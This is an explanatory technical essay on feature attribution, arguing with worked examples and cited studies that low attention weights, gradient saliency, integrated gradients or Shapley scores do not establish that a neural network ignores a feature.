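# Why low attention or gradient scores do not show that a model ignores a feature

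## Attention weights, gradient scores and what it means to ignore a feature

A neural network that sorts film reviews or medical scans into classes doesn't give reasons for its answers. One common way to explain a prediction is to use an attribution method, which scores how much each feature of the input mattered to that prediction. A feature is any part of the input that can be scored, such as a word, a pixel or a patch of an image. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, with high scores in strong colour and low scores pale. Two especially popular kinds of score are attention weights, which some models already compute when making a prediction, and gradient scores, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a very small change in a feature. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) describe methods based on gradients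 and attention as the most common after-the-fact explanations for image classifiers.

A model may use features that appear pale in a heatmap. Readers tend to conclude that the model ignored them and that the bright features drove the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give an example that shows how natural it is to infer that a model ignores words with low attention weights. A reviewer sat through a film wondering whether to leave the theater or sleep, and ended by calling it a waste of time. The model rated the review clearly negative, with an output of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The word "waste" stands out on the heatmap of the model's attention weights. Most people would underline the same word, so the heatmap is satisfying, but anyone who accepts it as an explanation also accepts, probably without noticing, that "leave the theater" and "sleep"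 played no part. Jain and Wallace then constructed different weights for the same review that emphasized "was", and the output was still 0.01.

### How an attention layer gets its weights

The model turns each of the review's T words into a vector. An encoder, in this case a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, converts those vectors into T new ones, the hidden states h_1 to h_T. A similarity function φ then compares each hidden state with a query vector Q and returns one number per position. In question answering Q represents the question; in plain classification a learned vector can do the same job. The softmax function turns these numbers into attention weights, the model uses the weights to add up the hidden states, and a final layer with parameters θ and output function σ makes the prediction:

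α = softmax(φ(h, Q))

h_α = Σ α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For three words with similarity scores of 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 8.757, so the weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. An exponential is never zero, so a softmax weight is never zero, though some sparse variants of attention do produce exact zeros. The pale words on the heatmap therefore all contribute something to the sum. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 words. If one word in such a review takes half the weight, the other 178 get an average of about 0.003 each, which barely shows on a heatmap, but together they have as much weight as the bright word.

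A second and more important complication is that the weight α_t applies to a hidden state, but the heatmap displays it on a word. A recurrent encoder lets every word influence every hidden state, so the vector at "waste" may well contain information from "sleep". Image models have the same problem. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that vectors from a bird's head predicted attributes of its wing almost as well as the wing's own vectors did, and vice versa. A model that gives a patch a low weight may therefore still use what the patch shows, because the vectors of other patches can contain that information.

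### Gradient scores

Gradient saliency needs no attention layer. It starts from a logit, the raw score z_c that a classifier gives class c before turning scores into probabilities, and takes the size of its derivative with respect to a feature:

saliency of feature i = |∂z_c / ∂x_i|

In a linear model, a feature's gradient score is the size of its coefficient, and a coefficient of zero means the feature has no effect at any value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient a natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. But a deep network is not linear, so its gradient at an input describes the model only very close to that input.

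Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so Jain and Wallace differentiate with respect to the entry that marks which word occupies a position. Because they hold the attention weights fixed, their score leaves out any effect a word has by shifting attention elsewhere.

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are variants of gradient saliency that produce cleaner pictures by altering the gradient as it passes back through the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, distinguish the three methods by how they treat the gradient at a ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Gradient saliency sets the gradient to zero wherever the unit's input was negative. DeconvNet instead sets negative gradient values to zero, and guided backpropagation does both.

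### Three strengths of "ignored"

"The model ignored this word" can mean at least three things:

- In the strict sense, no replacement of the feature changes the output, so long as the rest of the input stays fixed.
- In the removal sense, taking the feature out leaves the decision the same, the decision being the class that the model ranks first.
- In the local sense, a tiny change in the feature has no effect on the output. The derivative is zero.

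Most people have the strict sense in mind. A model that ignores a feature in the strict sense also ignores it in the other two, provided that "taking out" the feature means replacing it with a neutral value. The reverse is not true. Suppose that blanking "waste" raised the film review's output from 0.01 to 0.30. The review would still count as negative, so the model ignored "waste" in the removal sense, even though the word clearly affected the output.

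*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats Sundararajan and colleagues' standard counterexample for the local sense. The function is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is therefore zero, although resetting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

One difficulty with the removal sense is that somebody has to decide what counts as "absent". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. This method adds up gradients along a straight line from a chosen reference input to the real one. With the reference (0, 0), the two features get ½ each. With the reference (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The function multiplies by x₁, but x₁ scores zero because it has the same value in the reference and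 the input. Both results are correct, since each measures the change from a different reference. Poolpol and colleagues found the same dependence in real classifiers, where their ranking of heatmap methods changed with the way they removed image patches.

Theorists have turned something close to the strict sense of "ignore" into a requirement on attribution methods. Under this requirement, which Sarpong and Commey list as Sensitivity-(b), a feature must score zero if the model does not depend on it at all. A reader who sees a low score on a heatmap and concludes that the model ignores the feature is making the reverse inference, which Sensitivity-(b) does not justify. A companion requirement, Sensitivity-(a), partly addresses this. If the input and the reference differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement,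 as the function F shows.

A gradient of exactly zero shows that the model ignores a feature in the local sense, for one logit at one input, and a small gradient shows this roughly. Neither shows what happens when someone deletes the feature, because deletion is a large change. A tiny attention weight is some evidence that the model ignores a feature in the removal sense, but only when the feature is a hidden state, because dropping that vector from the sum will barely change the sum unless the vector is unusually large. It doesn't establish any of the three senses for the word at that position. Neither a low gradient nor a low attention weight establishes the strict sense.

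### Two kinds of error, two kinds of quality

A heatmap can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a feature that scores low although the model uses it, and a false positive is a feature that scores high although the model does not use it. Poolpol and colleagues say a faithful explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others, which rules out both errors. Only false negatives refute the claim that a model ignores low-scoring features. Much of the evidence against heatmaps concerns false positives, so it bears on that claim only indirectly.

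Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. The film-review heatmap is plausible because "waste" looks like a reason and "minutes" looks like a word that any good model would ignore, but this is not evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because a sensible-looking heatmap would signal a correct answer, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads an explanation of a model's recidivism prediction and takes it to be the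 real basis of the prediction. In such cases, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

One proposed check for features with low scores is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as least relevant and tests whether the decision stays the same. This check is sensible but imperfect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, and requires that the scores predict the effects of those interventions and that the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. By this definition, gradients fail the first requirement because sensitivity to tiny changes is a poor guide to the effects of the larger changes people care about. Removal tests fail the second because an input with parts missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

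### Measuring a change in the output

Experiments on attention need a number for how far an output moved. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If a two-class model goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the differences are 0.3 and 0.3, and the TVD is 0.3. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, here (0.75, 0.25), and takes the mean of the two results:

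JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i / m_i), with m = (p + q) / 2

For the same pair, the two sums are 0.072 and 0.054, so the JSD is 0.063. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. Some experiments use a cruder measure, the decision flip, a change in the class that the model ranks first.

| Output before | Output after | TVD | JSD | Decision flip |
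|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.063 | no |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.368 | yes |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | 0.0002 | yes |

A model's decision can flip after a trivial shift in its output probabilities and stay the same after a large one. An experiment that counts only flips will therefore miss features that the model used but that were not decisive.

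### What the critics tested

Critics argue that a low attention or gradient score does not guarantee that a model ignores a feature, because the model may use, even heavily, a feature that the heatmap shows as pale. This criticism rests mainly on three papers, which report different tests. Nie and colleagues analysed image classifiers mathematically and checked whether each method's picture changes when it is computed for a different class. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of text models with gradient and word-removal scores, and looked for other weights that would leave the output unchanged. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original and new outputs and how often the decision flipped. They say this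 tests the importance of hidden states, not input words, which is a lower bar than Jain and Wallace's.

None of these studies ran the direct test, which is to replace each of the lowest-scoring features with many other values and check whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace come closest. They removed every word in turn, including those with low attention, but they summarized each text with a single correlation across all its words, and a weak correlation could come from either the high-scoring words or the low-scoring ones.

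The papers also do not establish how often a low score misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that counterexamples to strict faithfulness are too easy to find, and they prefer a graded measure of how far to trust a method on a given model and task. Later work suggests that a method's reliability does vary. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, found that the same attention mechanism passed a faithfulness test in one setting (correlation 0.62) and failed it in the other (−0.28, not statistically significant).

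Nie and colleagues argue that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image regardless of the class. But they found that the plain gradient responds to the class, so it would be a mistake to cite their paper against gradient saliency in general.

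## What the mathematics allows a low score to mean

A single counterexample can refute the claim that a low attention or gradient score guarantees that a model ignores a feature, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand. Only experiments can show how often trained models behave like these examples. Working through the examples first is still useful because a low score can mislead for several unrelated reasons, and correcting for one often doesn't correct for the others.

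### A small weight on a large contribution

Suppose an attention layer gives three words weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The final layer turns each word's hidden state into a number, θ · h_t, and the three numbers are 0.1, 0 and 20. The weighted sum is

0.90 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.09 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.49

The third word has 2% of the attention, so it would be almost white on a heatmap, but it supplies about 82% of the sum. With a bias of −0.3, the total is 0.19, which is above zero, so the model's output is "positive". Deleting the third hidden state and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 lowers the total to −0.21 and changes the output to "negative".

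Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this effect in transformers, which are networks of stacked attention layers. Each layer has several "heads", each of which computes its own weights. A token (a word or a piece of one) contributes its weight α times a transformed vector f(x), so they argue for measuring the length of αf(x), not α alone. They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT, a transformer language model. The length of f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. In the head where it varied most, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

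Their main finding concerns false positives, where a token gets a high weight but contributes little. BERT's heads often put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors there are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weight is largest (rank correlation −0.69). Weights sum to 1, so when the separator takes most of the weight, ordinary words get low weights but may still supply most of the sum. Among ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

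A typical variation of 22% in length can't make up for a 45-fold difference in weight, like the one between 0.90 and 0.02. But a final layer also responds to a vector's direction, so the example doesn't need an unusually long vector. Two hidden states of equal length can contribute 20 and 0 if one points along θ and the other is at a right angle to it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the general case. Moving an amount δ of weight from source 2 to source 1 changes the attention output by δ(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors at the two sources. The move has no effect if the vectors are equal, but even a small δ can change the output substantially if they are very different.

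### Information from other positions

In the second example, the encoder computes h₁ = x₁ + x₃ and all the attention falls on position 1, so the output is x₁ + x₃. The third word has an attention weight of zero, but any change in x₃ changes the output by the same amount. Measuring vector lengths would not reveal this dependence, because x₃ reaches the output through the vector at position 1.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much BERT mixes information between tokens. For each hidden state, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token and then each token's share of the total. The median share of the token at the state's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. By this measure, a low attention weight on a word in a late layer is a low weight on a vector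 that gets about nine-tenths of its content from other words. Because the measure uses gradients, it describes only the effects of small changes to the input. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the original token from 93% of the last-layer states, so a state usually still identifies its own word, though it can also contain a great deal of other information.

They also prove that attention weights are often not identifiable, meaning that a head's output does not determine the weights that produced it. For example, if three tokens have vectors that are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) both give an output of 2, although the middle token gets 10% of the attention in the first case and 90% in the second. In general, with n tokens and vectors of d numbers, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the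 output. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. BERT's heads use vectors of 64 numbers, so an input of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions.

This proof is weaker evidence against low scores than it looks. The two sets of weights give the same output only while the vectors stay at 1, 2 and 3. If the middle one rises from 2 to 3, the first set gives 2.1 and the second gives 2.9. The middle token, which gets 10% of the attention in the first set, therefore has less influence there than in the second. Non-identifiability prevents anyone from working out the weights from the output, but it doesn't produce a false negative by itself, as mixing does.

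### Flat functions and redundant features

Gradients have their own problem, saturation: the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of zero at x = 2 because it is flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, partly to repair this. A feature's score is its distance from the reference input x′, also called the baseline, times the average gradient along the line to the real input:

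IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da

For F, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output, from 0 to 1.

When a network's final sigmoid saturates, flattening out near 0 or 1, it shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor. This has little effect on a heatmap because the features keep the same ranking. The heatmap becomes misleading when units deeper in the network saturate for some features but not others.

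*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a version with two features, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, both features have a gradient of zero. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also give them scores of zero, because these methods discard negative gradients and y falls as the ReLU's output rises. When both features equal 1, deleting either one leaves y at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Because the features are redundant, a test that deletes one at a time also gives each a score of zero.

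The simplest case of redundancy is max(x₁, x₂) with both features equal to 1. The output stays at 1 if either feature is removed but falls to 0 if both are. A model may well treat "awful" and "dreadful" this way when a review contains both. If the features can only be 0 or 1, each counts as ignored in the strict sense, since no replacement of that feature alone changes the output. But that sense covers only one feature at a time, so low scores for two individual words don't show that the output would stay the same if both were removed.

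*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) acknowledges this limit. Its method uses a learned model to predict from attention weights how deleting tokens would change a language model's output. The predictions were competitive with those of a much more compute-intensive method that deletes tokens anew for every example, so attention weights hold some information about the effects of deletion. But they capture only first-order effects and leave out interactions between tokens.

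Redundancy also makes scores depend on chance differences in training. If two features are near-duplicates, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it cannot be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds on this conflict with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A low score in one model is therefore poor evidence that the feature is uninformative, or that the next version of the model will ignore it.

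### The same probabilities from different logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and two classes, with logits z₁ = 3x and z₂ = 0. At x = 1 the probability of class 1 is e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953, and the gradient score of x for that class, dz₁/dx, is 3. Subtracting 3x from both logits gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −3x. This leaves the probabilities unchanged at every x, but z₁ no longer depends on x, so the gradient score for class 1 is zero at every input even though x is the model's only feature.

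*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes the same trick on a real image classifier, VGG19. The test used Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the outputs of a late layer to locate the important region of a picture. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner instead of the soccer ball, while those computed from probabilities did not change. An easy remedy is therefore to differentiate the probability or the training loss. Srinivas and Fleuret warn, however, that even loss gradients can differ a lot between models whose losses are close.

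This result required altering VGG19, but logit gradients often look sensible in unaltered networks too. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient of a logit indicates which changes would make an image more typical of its class. They trained networks to make this image model more or less accurate, and the quality of the gradient explanations rose and fell with its accuracy. If they are right, a pixel's low score in a logit heatmap may reveal more about what the class looks like than about how the classifier tells it from other classes.

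### The dummy axiom and its converse

Sensitivity-(b), also called the "dummy axiom", requires that an unused feature score zero. Under the full statement in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025), if replacing feature j never changes the output, whatever the rest of the input is, then j must score zero at every input.

The axiom requires that any feature the model doesn't depend on always scores zero. So if a feature has a nonzero score at some input, the model depends on it somewhere. But a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, because the axiom also allows features the model uses to score zero.

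*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains the axiom as a guarantee that an input with no effect scores zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes much the same wording from earlier work. Both statements are correct, but they are easy to confuse with the converse, that an input scoring zero has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) identifies this confusion in a study of cancer trials, where researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival.

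Integrated gradients fixes the saturation problem but can still produce false negatives. It satisfies the dummy axiom, which gives a score of 0 to any feature the function does not depend on, but a feature the function does depend on can also score 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example, though they use it to make a different point. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Yet resetting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

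Shapley values fail in a different way, because a feature's positive and negative effects can cancel. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, discuss a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. So x₁ determines which of the other two features matters. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. If only x₂ is known, learning x₁ raises the expected output from ¾ to 1. If only x₃ is known, learning x₁ lowers it from ¾ to ½. These effects cancel, and learning x₁ changes nothing in the remaining cases, so its Shapley value is exactly 0.

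Flipping x₁ alone wouldn't change the answer at this input, so x₁ is also ignored in the strict sense. But flipping x₁ and x₃ together does change the answer, and flipping x₃ alone does not. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The set "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" is one such set, so x₁ is relevant. They report that relevant features with a score of zero are not uncommon among the classifiers they examined.

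### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. A method is linear, in their sense, if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

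The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

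If a model has a single feature, completeness forces that feature's score to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, whatever the model does between the two points. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and the model f(x) = |2x − 1|. The output is 1 at both ends, so the score is 0, but the slope at the input is 2, and moving x to ½ lowers the output to 0. A constant function also gets a score of 0, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the problem remains with more features. If a model uses only one of its many features, completeness and the dummy axiom together force that feature's score to be this same difference.

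Bilodeau and colleagues frame the consequence as a statistical test in which a user decides from the scores whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The user has some chance of correctly identifying a sensitive model and some chance of correctly identifying an insensitive one. In the worst case for each, these chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

The least favourable model is a harsh standard, since training may never produce it. Two results address this objection. In a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the score and the slope disagreed in sign at least a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether large scores identified the features that changed the output most. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing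 almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image tests covered only single pixels, which seldom matter much, so they are weak evidence about whether it is safe to dismiss a whole low-scoring region.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or attention weights, because neither is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is perfectly reliable for determining whether the output reacts to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Their work gives reason to doubt that a more sophisticated score would make it safe to read zero as "unused".

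None of the later work considered here disputes the proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) comes closest to a reply. It describes the failure of simple additive explanations for highly non-linear models as unsurprising, and proves that they fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scoring whole groups of features avoids that failure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the result to axioms they consider too restrictive, and build a framework that keeps linearity but drops completeness and the dummy axiom.

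### When the inference holds

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, the inference from a low score to a small effect is valid if the explanation states its baseline. The score w_i(x_i − x′_i) is exactly the amount the output would change if feature i were reset to its baseline value, so a small score means a small change. If the score is zero, either x_i equals its baseline value or w_i is zero, in which case the model ignores the feature in the strict sense. Small scores also add up, so a hundred features that score 0.01 each move the output by 1 in total.

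*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. The experiment compared two networks that gave identical outputs for images of handwritten digits, one taking pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks. In a linear model, for example, a black pixel with a coefficient of 3 scores 0 in the first coding and −3 in the second. With a black image as the baseline, the heatmaps no longer depended on the coding.

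Nearly linear models come close to this ideal. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method that is complete, linear and obeys the dummy axiom gives the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. For a deep network with thousands of input features, this bound may be too loose to be useful.

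A similar limit holds for attention if the claim is about a hidden state rather than a word. Suppose each hidden state's contribution to the sum, before weighting, is between −B and B. Then deleting a state with weight α and rescaling the others changes the sum by at most 2Bα/(1 − α). With α = 0.02 and B = 2, this is about 0.08, too little to flip a total of 0.19. In the first example, B was 20, so the limit was 0.82, which is large enough to allow a flip.

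Very small transformers can nearly ignore most of the words in their input. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes one-layer, one-head classifiers whose attention concentrated on very few tokens, although any token in the input was enough to predict the label. Changing one token could easily reverse the prediction. This sensitivity gradually disappeared as the models gained heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

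Scores can also justify discarding a feature across a whole dataset, provided they are computed on suitable data. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every point where data can occur. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the function's values there can offset the rest. To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data table independently and compute the scores on the shuffled table, so that the average covers those combinations too. If the average size of a feature's score is then at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε, where d is the number of features and outputs lie between 0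 and 1. A useful guarantee requires a very small ε. With ten features, guaranteeing a typical error below 0.05 requires an ε of 0.000025.

Where none of these conditions holds, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the scores and querying the model directly: change the feature, run the model again and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, then n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

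1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially when features have to vary together, as they must if the test is to catch redundancy. For ten pixels and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

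## Image maps that barely change with the predicted class

Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of trained weights. They made heatmaps for the logit of the winning class and for the logits of a few randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient's maps were noisy but changed greatly from class to class. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation had a visible fault. They produced clean pictures of the cat, but the pictures were almost the same for every class.

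A heatmap that looks the same for "tabby" and for an unrelated class can't explain why the network predicted "tabby" rather than the other class. Whether it also misleads readers about the pale, low-scoring pixels depends on how the heatmap was computed.

### What each method does at a ReLU

All three methods send a signal backwards from a logit, layer by layer, to the pixels. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) breaks DeconvNet's version into three operations. At a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, the signal returns to the position of that value. At a ReLU, DeconvNet sets negative signals to zero. At a convolutional layer, it applies the layer's filters in reverse. An ordinary gradient computation handles pooling and convolutional layers the same way as DeconvNet, so the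 methods differ only at the ReLUs.

As explained earlier, the plain gradient blocks signals at units with a negative input, DeconvNet blocks negative signals, and guided backpropagation blocks both.

| Input to the unit | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient gives the true derivative in every row. When the input is 1 and the signal is −2, raising the input would lower the logit, but both altered methods set the signal to 0. When the input is −1, the unit is switched off, so a tiny change in the input does not affect the logit, but DeconvNet still passes back the signal of 3.

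Nie and colleagues point out that the common explanation of such maps, by analogy with the coefficients of a linear model, is incomplete. A linear model has no ReLUs, so the three methods would produce identical maps for it. The analogy therefore doesn't explain why two of them give clean pictures in a real network and the third gives noise.

### Why guided backpropagation gives back the image

To find the reason, Nie and colleagues began with a network that has learned nothing. It has three layers: the input image, a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. The convolutional layer slides N small filters over the image and passes each response through a ReLU. If w_i is a filter, y_j is a patch of the image and V_ijk is an output weight, the logit of class k is

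f_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j V_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j)

All the filters and output weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever logit it starts from (Theorem 1). The plain gradient and DeconvNet return random noise (Theorem 2).

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate the mechanism with a two-pixel patch and eight filters, which can all be drawn as arrows on a page. Suppose the filters are arrows of equal length at 45° intervals, and the patch is an arrow at 20°. A filter responds positively if it points within 90° of the patch, so the ReLUs keep the filters at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. These four add up to an arrow at 22.5°, very close to the patch, because their components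 perpendicular to the patch mostly cancel.

The plain gradient multiplies each of these filters by its output weight before adding them. If the weights for one class are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the sum points to −67.5°, nearly at a right angle to the patch. A class with the opposite weights gets an arrow in the opposite direction. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. For the first class it adds the filters at −45° and 45°, which gives 0°, and for the other class it adds those at 0° and 90°, which gives 45°. Both arrows are within 25° of the patch, and with many random filters both would converge to the patch's direction.

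DeconvNet also drops negative weights, but it keeps the filters that the ReLUs had switched off. Those filters point in every direction, so they average out and leave only noise.

In the general case, the average contribution of a filter after the ReLU is a multiple of the patch:

E[w_i · 1(w_i · y_j > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y_j/‖y_j‖

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Putting the patches back in place and adding up the overlaps gives the image. The result does not depend on the class because the positive parts of the output weights have the same average for every class. The theorem holds only approximately because the formula restores faint and vivid patches at the same strength, so the proof has to assume that all patches have the same length ‖y_j‖. The proof also neglects the image's borders.

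The number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of values in each filter. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 values, and according to Nie and colleagues, an error below 0.1 then requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. A typical convolutional network has close to that many.

The current version of the paper includes an acknowledgement to Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of Theorem 1, but doesn't describe the error. Most likely, the earlier proof used a distribution of weights that left out the zeros produced by the ReLU. A Gaussian weight that has passed through a ReLU is zero half the time, so its mean is c/√(2π), or about 0.40c, which is the value in the current proof. Averaging only the positive weights would give √(2/π)c, or about 0.80c. The closing lines of the proof still contain a constant that fits only this larger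 value, and the proof of Theorem 2 still uses the distribution without zeros. Including the zeros halves two averages and so divides the whole map by four. This doesn't affect the theorem's conclusion, because the method rescales the map before displaying it.

### Pooling, depth and training

Real image classifiers usually have max-pooling layers, which make DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. A switched-off unit outputs zero, so it rarely has the largest value in its neighbourhood. DeconvNet returns the signal to the positions with the largest values, so the signal mostly reaches units that were switched on. Guided backpropagation imposes this condition directly. The match is imperfect because a pool may contain several active units or none, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

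Adding more layers changes little because the signal that arrives at the first convolutional layer of a deep random network is again approximately a set of independent Gaussian numbers, so the three-layer argument still applies.

The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Trained filters no longer point in every direction. Many in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and drop out of the map, and later layers remove further patches. The map would then be a copy of the image with some of the background missing. To explain why the copy is the same for every class, Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly identical. They infer that the backward signals from any two units give nearly the same map. If so, any mixture of these signals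 with positive weights also gives that map.

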